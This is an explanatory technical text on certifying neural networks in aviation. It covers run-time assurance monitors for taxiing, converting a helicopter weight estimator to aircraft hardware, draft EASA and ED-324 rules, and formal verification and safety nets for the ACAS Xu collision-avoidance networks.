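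Engineers using run-time assurance instead accept that the network may behave unexpectedly and limit the harm it can do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the main elements as a monitor that watches the system and a backup controller that intervenes when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known form, the backup replaces the main controller completely. Other forms change the main controller's commands only as much as safety requires.

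The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turning F-16, which went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft. As He and Schumann summarise it, developers treat the network's output as untrusted even when its inputs are sound. A separately certified conventional program monitors the network. If the network becomes unreliable, a switch hands control to a trusted fallback, which may be less capable. Developers can apply established software standards to the monitor, switch and fallback. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers do not have to verify these parts again each time the main controller changes, which is a considerable advantage if the network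 needs retraining.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the idea to taxiing. According to Collins Aerospace, where he works, the demonstration used Boeing's own taxiing platform. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocity.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
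- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration.

A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, normally the one from GPS. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft will be when it stops, and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve. It also avoids some unnecessary stops, which are hazardous on a runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did, and helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing. The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

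Cofer tested the design with networks that were deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The tests show that the architecture can contain a defect its designers expected, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often the architecture would fail.

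### How early the switch must occur

The monitor must switch before the aircraft breaks a safety limit, while it can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe because the car can no longer stop in time.

Suppose that an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline and that the network lets it drift with its nose 6 degrees off course. The monitor checks its position once a second, and the switch and brakes take another second to respond, so two seconds can pass before the aircraft begins to slow down. It then brakes at 2 metres per second squared while continuing in a straight line. The monitor's estimate of position may be wrong by 1 metre. If v is the speed in metres per second, the latest safe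 switching point is:

distance from the centreline = 10 − 1 − sin 6° × (2v + v²/4)

The terms in brackets are the distance the aircraft travels during the delay and the distance it needs to brake.

| Speed | Distance travelled before stopping | Sideways drift | Latest switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (10 knots) | 16 m | 1.7 m | 7.3 m from the centreline |
| 10 m/s (19 knots) | 45 m | 4.7 m | 4.3 m from the centreline |
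| 15 m/s (29 knots) | 86 m | 9.0 m | on the centreline |

At 10 metres per second, the monitor has to act 4.5 seconds before the aircraft would cross the limit, and at 15 metres per second it has no margin even if the aircraft is on the centreline. EASA's description of a Boeing taxiing system gives a maximum speed of 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, so a monitor would have to restrict the speed or heading well before the aircraft came near the edge. If the network steered further off course during the two-second delay, the monitor would have to switch even earlier.

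Agogino and colleagues give 0.1 seconds and 1 second as typical update intervals for the monitoring software that He and Schumann used. The shorter interval would help by moving the switching point at 10 metres per second from 4.3 to 5.2 metres.

Waiting to be sure gives the aircraft more time to drift. To avoid false alarms, one of He and Schumann's rules allows an aircraft already near the edge to point outwards for up to ten seconds. Their aircraft taxied slowly, but the one in this example, taxiing at 10 metres per second, would drift more than 10 metres in that time. Another rule limits how often the system may switch between controllers, because rapid switching could itself make the aircraft hard to control.

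### Shared cameras and missing fallbacks

A monitor gives little protection if it fails together with the network. Cofer's vision monitor, like the network, needs a clear picture, so glare or an obscured centreline could affect both. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives its checks from TaxiNet itself, so they depend on the network even more closely. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed. Such a check may filter out many bad estimates, but it can miss an error that produces normal-looking activity in the network. When an image does not pass, the aircraft also needs another way to steer, or it needs to stop.

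Shadows do not affect GPS or inertial sensors, which answers part of this objection. But the three estimates in Cofer's design are not fully independent. The vision monitor resets the GPS position, and either one can supply the starting point for the inertial estimate, so an error in the vision monitor could spread to the others. Inertial estimates also deteriorate quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

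GPS may be accurate enough to check the network but not to replace it, because a monitor needs less accuracy than a steering system. An error of 3 metres would make it impossible to hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line, but a monitor could still keep it on the runway. Allowing for that error in the example above would move the switching point at 10 metres per second from 4.3 to 2.3 metres, so the monitor would often stop an aircraft that was only slightly outside its normal range.

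Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the safety limit is a position and the fallback is to brake. Pedestrian detection is harder, since a monitor that could detect every missed pedestrian would have to be a good pedestrian detector itself. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) stresses that monitors for such networks need rigorous design, and that data from outside the operating domain are important to it. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes learned monitors. Developers would then have to justify the monitor's dataset, even though the monitor was supposed to make the network's dataset less critical.

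Some functions may also lack a fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and an aircraft taking off can no longer stop on the runway after a certain point. Cofer's team planned to work on collision avoidance, landing and take-off next. A landing aircraft can usually climb away and try again, so a fallback exists for most of the approach. For other functions, engineers may have to design a fallback before they can use the architecture.

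Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that run-time assurance is sometimes inappropriate and that the main controller must still be trusted to some degree. The original TaxiNet left the runway in 9.1 per cent of its 30-second simulated runs, so even a perfect monitor would have had to intervene in at least that share of them.

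## A helicopter weight estimator moved from the training computer to the aircraft

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator, not on an aircraft's computer. To install a network in an aircraft, engineers convert it into a program for different hardware, and the converted network may not behave exactly like the one they tested. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, studied this step with a network that estimates a helicopter's weight.

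### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

EUROCAE attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in its description of the group writing ED-324. Pai calls a frozen network deterministic, and so do Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020). Both descriptions can be right, because people use "deterministic" in four different senses.

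One is variation between training runs. Freezing the weights ends it for the installed network, but it returns whenever the developers retrain.

Another is variation in arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A network adds thousands of such numbers. A parallel processor may add them in whatever order its units finish, so even the same machine can give slightly different outputs on different runs.

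People also call a network non-deterministic when its execution time varies, or when its behaviour is repeatable but hard to predict. Forsberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel can be any of about 16.8 million colours, so the number of possible images has almost 1.9 million digits. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these images.

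If engineers freeze the weights and fix the number format, rounding and order of operations, a working computer will always give the same output for the same input. But a different computer may give a slightly different output, the execution time may still vary, and nobody can predict every output without running the network.

### Two Vs in a row

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process, made up of two Vs, that EASA developed with Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company.

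In the first V, engineers derive requirements for the ML component, prepare the data, and choose candidate network designs and the measures for judging them. They then train the candidates, select one and evaluate it on the test data. Cima and colleagues allow developers to try several networks on the test data only under careful control, because reusing that data can invalidate the result, as may have happened with the runway-sign classifier.

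In the second V, engineers convert the selected network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there, checking its accuracy, execution time and memory use. An independent check then confirms that the developers used the data correctly throughout. The process ends with conventional verification of the system requirements.

The draft standard ED-324 follows the same pattern. SAE International, a US-based standards body, is developing it jointly with EUROCAE under the number ARP6983. According to slides on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

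### Rules still in draft

Neither EASA's rules nor ED-324 was final in autumn 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the comments.

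EASA (2026) also released proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers operations with no person present.

The planned publication date of ED-324 has moved several times. SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the two organisations planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026. In autumn 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EASA's rule proposal refers to this draft, so an applicant who prepares evidence now must allow for changes in both documents.

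### What the installed network must preserve

The weight estimator takes 20 measurements at each of 16 successive moments and outputs one number. It is a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step and carries information from one step to the next. Its developers trained it in Keras, a widely used training library. They had 4,288 verification samples with known correct answers.

ED-324 places a written description of the network between the two Vs. It contains the operations, their connections and the final weights, but nothing that matters only for training. The software team uses this description to build the version for the aircraft and must show that this version keeps the network's verified properties. EASA and ED-324 let developers choose how to show this.

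Developers could repeat every test from the first V on the aircraft's computer. They could instead reproduce the training library's arithmetic exactly, but that is expensive and applies to only one version of a library that changes often. Valot and colleagues propose a method that requires neither.

Under their definition, the installed network preserves the semantics of the trained one if it implements the written description and still meets every error limit that the trained network met. Its outputs may differ slightly from the trained network's, as long as every error measure stays within its limit.

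To guarantee this, the developers leave part of each limit unused in the first V:

if M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g and |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ ε for every input x, then M(f, f₂) ≤ R

f is the true answer, f₁ is the trained network's output, and f₂ is the installed network's output. M is the size of an error measure, and R is its limit. The budget g is the part of the limit the developers reserve for conversion, and ε is the largest deviation they can allow between the two networks. For measures where a higher score is better, the trained network must exceed the minimum by g.

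The mean error is the simplest case. The limit is 0.07, in the units of the network's output, and the trained network has a mean error of 0.053, which leaves a margin of 0.07 − 0.053 = 0.017. On any sample, the installed network's error cannot exceed the trained network's error plus the deviation between their outputs. If no deviation exceeds 0.017, the installed network's mean error therefore cannot exceed 0.07.

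Valot and colleagues make a similar calculation for seven other measures and apply the strictest result to all of them. The strictest result comes from R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the estimates account for. The trained network scores 0.841 and the minimum is 0.83, which by their calculation allows a deviation of 0.008.

Their formula for R² is too lenient, though, because it uses the network's bias, which is the average error with positive and negative errors cancelling out. Suppose a network is 0.05 too high on one sample and 0.05 too low on another, so its bias is zero. If conversion moves each answer another 0.01 away from the correct value, the mean squared error rises by 0.0011, from 0.0025 to 0.0036, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001. Replacing the estimator's bias of 0.017 with its mean absolute error of 0.053 gives a safe bound and reduces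 the permitted deviation from 0.008 to about 0.003.

### How exact the description must be

A description limited to "multiply the inputs by the weights and add the results" leaves many choices to the software team. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical operations | Number formats |
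| SL1 | Number formats and what happens when a result is too large | Order of operations |
| SL2 | Order of every operation, and approximations for functions such as exponentials | Use of the processor's hardware |
| SL3 | Registers, arithmetic units and rounding | Nothing that affects the output |

A number format needs a rule for results that are too large for it. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so it cannot hold the result of 127 + 1. Some programs wrap around to −128, while others stay at 127. If an estimator's output jumped from its highest value to its lowest, it could cause errors in every function that used it.

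The processor can also affect the network's output. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once at the end instead of twice. For example, with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 gives zero. A processor that rounds only after subtracting gives 0.0001. The compiler often decides which method the program uses, so changing a compiler setting can change the output.

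Two networks that match at SL3 give identical outputs, so their developers do not have to reserve any of the error budget for differences between them. A less exact match takes less work to achieve, but the trained network must then be more accurate to leave room for those differences.

Valot and colleagues wrote their descriptions in ONNX, a format that many ML tools use to exchange networks. An ONNX file records a network's operations in order, the version of each operation, how data flow between them, and the weights. ONNX roughly reaches SL0, but some of its definitions lack important details. It does not reach SL1 because it does not define what happens when a number exceeds its format's range. A working group called SONNX has begun a safety-related profile of ONNX that will define the operations more strictly.

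An exporter converts the Keras network to ONNX, and a code generator converts the ONNX file to C. Valot and colleagues always had to modify the exported file because the generators supported only some ONNX operations. None of the generators they considered supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so they rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, Ansys's model-based design tool, and used its code generator.

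In this case engineers drew a diagram, but only to reproduce a function that training had already determined. A reviewer could find a missing connection by comparing the diagram with the ONNX file layer by layer, but this would not make the weights any easier to interpret.

### Results on the aircraft processor

The researchers ran the SCADE version on an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor designed for embedded systems. This version used the same 32-bit floating-point numbers as the trained network. They also ran lower-precision versions, which take up less memory and often run faster, but on an Intel server.

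| Version | Largest deviation from the trained network | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, PowerPC | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), server | 0.003 | yes |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | no |
| BF16, server | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | no |

On the PowerPC, the largest deviation was more than 4,000 times smaller than the stricter limit of 0.003 and about 75,000 times smaller than the trained network's mean error. Moving the network to the aircraft processor therefore added almost no error on the tested samples, but it preserved all the errors the network already made.

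The integer versions show the effect of quantisation, which replaces each number with the nearest value in a limited set. A 14-bit integer can represent 16,384 values. If these cover the range from −1 to 1, the steps between them are about 0.0001. The steps are four times as large with 12 bits and sixteen times as large with 10 bits. The deviation in the final estimate is larger than one step because rounding errors accumulate through the network.

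BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps only 8 significant bits while FP16 keeps 11. BF16 covers almost the same range as 32-bit floating point, but precision matters more than range for this estimator. Under the stricter limit, the 16-bit and 14-bit integers still pass and the three failing versions still fail. FP16 is so close to the limit that the rounded figures don't show whether it passes.

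The researchers did not test 8-bit integers, which many embedded accelerators use. The trend suggests that converting this network to 8 bits without retraining would fail. Developers can include the rounding in training, but that produces new weights, so they would have to repeat the first V.

A version that fails the deviation test may still meet all the original limits, because the rule assumes that every sample deviates by the maximum and in the worst direction, which is unlikely. A developer who wanted to use BF16 could measure R² and the other scores directly against the true answers, and the version might pass. But this would lose the method's main advantage, which is that the software team does not need the true answers.

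### Samples are not a proof

The inequality is a mathematical guarantee only if the deviation stays within the limit for every relevant input. Valot and colleagues measured the deviation on 4,288 samples. If those samples were independent and representative of actual flights, finding no deviation above the limit would support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one input in 1,400 exceeds it. The same calculation applies to pedestrian encounters and runway approaches.

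The very small deviations make a much lower rate plausible, but they do not rule out an unusual input that causes an overflow or takes the program through an untested branch. EASA's concept paper limits this verification to the test set. Valot and colleagues think this may be insufficient or inappropriate, because a test set that represents ordinary flights may not contain the inputs that cause the largest rounding errors.

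Engineers could easily generate millions more samples, including extreme values that a helicopter rarely produces, because both networks can run on inputs for which the true weight is unknown. They could also calculate an upper limit on the accumulated rounding error. Rounding normally changes the result of each 32-bit operation by at most one part in 17 million, so an analyst can track the worst-case error through the layers. Such limits are usually far higher than the deviations that tests find, but this estimator has a large margin for error. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof to future work.

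Their two worked examples both output quantities such as weight, for which a small deviation has a small effect. A detector also makes yes-or-no decisions, which a small deviation can reverse. SMIRK reports a pedestrian when the network's score exceeds 0.448, so if a score of 0.4481 on the training computer became 0.4479 in the car, SMIRK would no longer report the pedestrian. Valot and colleagues extend the method to classifiers and detectors by recalculating the accuracy for a range of assumed deviations and finding the largest deviation that keeps the accuracy above the minimum. For bounding boxes, they move each corner in the direction that reduces the overlap most. They did not test this extension on an installed detector.

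### Comparison with back-to-back testing

Valot and colleagues essentially do back-to-back testing, but they compare the trained network with its installed version instead of a diagram with its generated code. This step is among the closest in ML development to established practice. Engineers can make the comparison without explaining what the network has learned, and they can develop the code itself under DO-178C.

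The method also improves on back-to-back tests, where engineers often choose the permitted difference by judgement. Here they derive it from the limits on performance. The system's safety assessment still needs to justify those limits. The weight estimator's limits came from the network's designer.

Test cases are harder to justify for a network than for a state machine. Engineers can test every transition in a state machine and see in the diagram any they have missed, but code coverage does not show when they have compared enough of a network's outputs.

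The tools also lack the qualification available for conventional code generators and checkers. Valot and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether the converted network is equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified or has long service experience, or the network is reviewed before and after conversion. They cite a survey that reports many compatibility problems with ONNX converters. Comparing the two networks' outputs can reveal a conversion fault only if it changes the output for one of the tested inputs.

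### When the answer arrives

At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car travels almost 2 metres further before it brakes if the system is delayed by 100 milliseconds. Engineers therefore need to know the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a program can take on a particular processor for any permitted input.

Most networks perform the same multiplications and additions for every input, so their loops always run the same number of times. This makes their running time easier to predict than that of much conventional software. The code around the network often takes a variable amount of time. For example, an object detector usually produces many overlapping boxes, and ordinary code removes the duplicates. This can take longer for a crowded street than for an empty one, so engineers need to limit the number of boxes.

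Memory is a larger problem. Suppose a network has one million weights and runs on a processor with a billion clock cycles per second. Reading a weight takes 4 cycles from the cache, a small fast memory, and 100 cycles from main memory. Reading all the weights therefore takes 4 milliseconds if they are all in the cache and 100 milliseconds if none are. If three other processor cores share the main memory and each can delay every read by another 100 cycles, the total can rise to 400 milliseconds. An analyst who cannot rule out that case has to allow for 400 milliseconds, even if every measured run took less than 10.

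The T1042 has four cores, so its users have to consider such delays. Graphics processors (GPUs) are even harder to analyze. They suit neural networks because they run thousands of operations at once, but manufacturers disclose little about how the hardware orders those operations, so engineers can measure execution times but cannot reliably calculate the maximum. Forsberg and colleagues expect deep networks to need highly parallel commercial hardware of this kind. They also warn that a hardware component's good record in other products may count for less, because a neural network uses it differently.

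ACETONE, a code generator that De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues presented in 2022, makes the calculation easier by producing simple C code with a predictable structure. A separate program with an accurate model of the processor can then analyse the compiled code and calculate an upper limit on its execution time. Valot and colleagues used ACETONE for their second network, which estimates loads on a helicopter. The generated code's output on the PowerPC differed from the trained network's by at most 0.0000007, but they report no execution times. ACETONE could not convert the weight estimator because it does not support that network's recurrent layers.

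Valot and colleagues switched off compiler optimisation, which reduces the risk of unexpected changes to the arithmetic but usually makes programs slower. A developer may therefore have to choose a smaller network to meet an execution deadline, and then show that it is still accurate enough.

A timer like the one in the antilock controller works equally well for a network. Conventional code starts the timer when the network receives an input. If no output arrives in time, the code switches to a fallback and discards any late result. The timer needs no information about the network's weights. But if the network is often late, the fallback has to be good enough for regular use.

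## A collision-avoidance network checked against a complete table of correct answers

Valot and colleagues had 4,288 samples with known answers for their weight estimator. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, engineers have an answer for each of about 450 million situations, because the system was a table before anyone proposed replacing it with neural networks. They can find every entry that a network gets wrong. They can also use formal verification, which proves or disproves statements about whole ranges of inputs, to check the network's outputs between the entries.

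ACAS Xu uses seven quantities to describe an encounter with another aircraft: its distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers calculated a score for every advisory in every situation. A higher score means a worse expected outcome. In flight, the system looks up the scores and picks the advisory with the lowest score.

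### Gigabytes on a small computer

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory, each of which covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), estimates that a computer would need at least 4 GiB of memory for the system. The latest variants of one common flight management computer have 512 MB.

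Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the tables with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and nine time values. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs for the scores. Its weights take about 53 KB, so the whole set needs 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023), who worked on certifying such a system, reports a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB.

Unlike a pedestrian detector, an ACAS Xu network only has to memorise a finite table, so developers can train and test it on the same entries, and overfitting does no harm.

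Memorising the table is still difficult. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 per cent of points where the entry is "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 per cent of points where it is a turn. Most entries are "clear of conflict", so an average over all of them would have hidden the lower agreement on turns.

The comparison counts choosing "weak left" instead of "strong left" as the same size of error as choosing "left" instead of "right", so it does not measure how dangerous the errors are. Boniol and colleagues also do not say whether Julian's team trained the networks on exactly these tables. A difference between versions of the tables could explain part of the disagreement.

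### A proof about two neurons

Formal verification is easiest to follow on a very small network. This one has a single input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Its two neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = ReLU(4x − 1)

b = ReLU(3 − 4x)

y = a + b

Suppose the output y must stay below 4. The verifier works forwards from the range of the input. If x is between 0 and 1, then 4x − 1 is between −1 and 3, so a is between 0 and 3. The same is true of b, so the sum y is between 0 and 6.

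The calculated maximum of 6 is above the limit, but this does not settle whether the output can exceed the limit, because the calculation assumed that both neurons could reach 3 at once. Neuron a reaches 3 only when x is 1, and b only when x is 0. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is on (positive) or off (zero).

| a | b | Values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
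|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 0.25 | 3 − 4x | 3 |
| on | on | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| on | off | 0.75 to 1 | 4x − 1 | 3 |
| off | off | none | – | – |

Within each case the network is a linear formula, so its largest value is easy to find. The output does not exceed 3 in any case, which proves the property for every x, including untested values. If the limit were 2.5, x = 0 in the first case would be a counterexample, because it gives y = 3. An engineer can run the network on that input to see the failure.

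The number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one at a time. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating tighter bounds. For inputs between −1 and 3, for instance, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line joining its end points. In the example, this gives a ≤ 3x and b ≤ 3 − 3x. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x terms cancel, giving y ≤ 3 without any splitting. The best current tools split cases only when these bounds don't settle the answer.

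The same method works for advisories. If a verifier proves that the score for "strong left" minus the score for "clear of conflict" is always positive in some range, the network can never choose "strong left" there.

### From days to seconds

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented the first solver of this kind designed for neural networks and tried it on the early ACAS Xu networks. Previous certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz's team considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. The team wrote ten properties, each stating what the network should do when its inputs lie in certain ranges. Verifying a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

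The competition still includes these networks. Its organisers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, and allow 116 seconds per query. In 2026, three of the 13 tools answered every query, usually within a few seconds. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster computers, because these tools ran on graphics processors. The three tools proved the property in 139 queries and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the networks violated the property in about a quarter of the queries.

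The results for larger networks vary much more. The table shows those of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of the YOLOv2 detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
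| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size alone does not decide whether a tool succeeds. The tools found no counterexamples for the largest network in the table and no proofs for the much smaller traffic-sign networks. The queries also differ in difficulty. Some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, which restricts the network's behaviour far more than allowing a small change to every pixel.

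Verifiers are software and can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. The organisers can reject a false report of a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network, while the winner proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases in which one was easy to find.

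The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A good competition result is useful evidence, but an aviation assessor would also ask for tool qualification, as they would for the code checkers used in model-based design. Alternatively, verifiers could output their proofs for a small, trusted program to check, which the competition's organisers name as a long-term goal.

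### Exact proofs and rounded programs

Many verification algorithms are based on exact real arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds its results. In the earlier three-digit example, the computer rounded an exact sum of 1,008 to 1,010. A proof that the output never exceeds 1,009 would be mathematically correct, but the program's output would still exceed that limit. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have warned of this gap between a verified network and the program that runs it. For ACAS Xu, the danger is greatest where two advisories have nearly equal scores, because a tiny rounding error can change which one is lower.

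The competition has the same problem with counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance. Two tools could therefore contradict each other and both be right, if one proved the exact property and the other disproved a looser version. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate their outputs with one fixed version of a reference program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this program also rounds, so borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere.

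Developers can allow for rounding by leaving a margin in the proof. If rounding can raise the output by at most 10 and the limit is 1,009, they need to prove that the exact output never exceeds 999. The proof would then fail for the sum above, as it should. The margin must cover the rounding error for every possible input, so the differences that Valot and colleagues measured on samples are not enough to set it. The verifier must also allow for rounding in its own calculations. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that their tool does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

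### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net is a stored table of correct outputs used wherever a network is known to disagree with its specification. Developers build and use it in three steps:

1. They run the network on every entry in the original table.
2. They store each input for which the network gives the wrong advisory, together with the right one.
3. In flight, the program searches this store first and uses the network only if it finds nothing.

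With this method, the developers know every disagreement between the network and the table before the aircraft takes off, whereas a run-time assurance monitor has to detect a problem as it develops. Even a poor network gives a correct system, though it needs a larger store of corrections.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. VCAS gives vertical advisories, such as "do not climb". The researchers varied the size of the networks and trained each version five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Training them only to pick the right advisory, rather than to reproduce all the scores, also helped.

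| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the store, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report that the safety nets reduce the system's size by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one order of magnitude for VCAS. Both systems would fit into 512 MB. Computing an answer takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and ACAS X needs an answer only about once per second.

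The size comparison is misleading, however, because it starts from the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, a much larger problem than HCAS or VCAS. An advisory fits in one byte, so a plain list of the correct advisories would take up about 2.2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, both smaller than the safety nets.

Most of the VCAS store is overhead, at around 280 bytes per point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain list. The HCAS system would remain larger than its list, because its networks alone are larger than the list. The researchers warn against using their figures to predict the size of a production system. A grid for the full range of ACAS Xu encounters would have about 1.2 billion points in each part.

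### Compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables exactly, using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the binary digits of the input until it reaches an advisory. When two routes lead to the same remaining tests, the diagram stores those tests only once, which saves a great deal of space because large areas of the table contain the same advisory.

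The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each. Part of the reduction from 944 MB comes from leaving out the scores, so the researchers consider about 94 MB per table the fair comparison. They turned the diagrams into C code and checked it against every table entry. On four embedded boards, the diagram they timed took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. Its longest run was also shorter than the networks' on every board.

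The diagrams cannot handle several intruders at once because they lack the scores that ACAS Xu combines across intruders before choosing an advisory. The DLR networks have the same limitation, since they learned only which advisory is best. A developer who has a complete table should therefore try exact compression first, and use a network only for a good reason, such as needing scores.

### Between the grid points

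A real encounter almost never falls on a grid point, so the DLR software rounds each measurement to the nearest point before consulting the store or the network. HCAS has 41 bearings for the full circle, so neighbouring ones are 9 degrees apart on average. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, the rounding can shift its assumed position sideways by about 1,600 feet. The guarantee of 100 per cent correct outputs means that the system agrees with the table at the chosen grid point, but the table's advisory there may differ from the best one for the actual encounter.

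Sources disagree on what the original system does between table entries. Boniol and colleagues say it uses the nearest entry, while Christensen and colleagues say it interpolates between the scores of neighbouring entries. If it interpolates, a safety net that matches every table entry can still give a different advisory from the original system in flight.

The first safety net, which Damour, De Grancey and colleagues described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), offered a stronger guarantee. They divided the space between grid points into boxes and used formal verification to check each box as a whole. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner of a box, for example, the network should output "strong left" everywhere inside it. Any box they could not verify went into the store.

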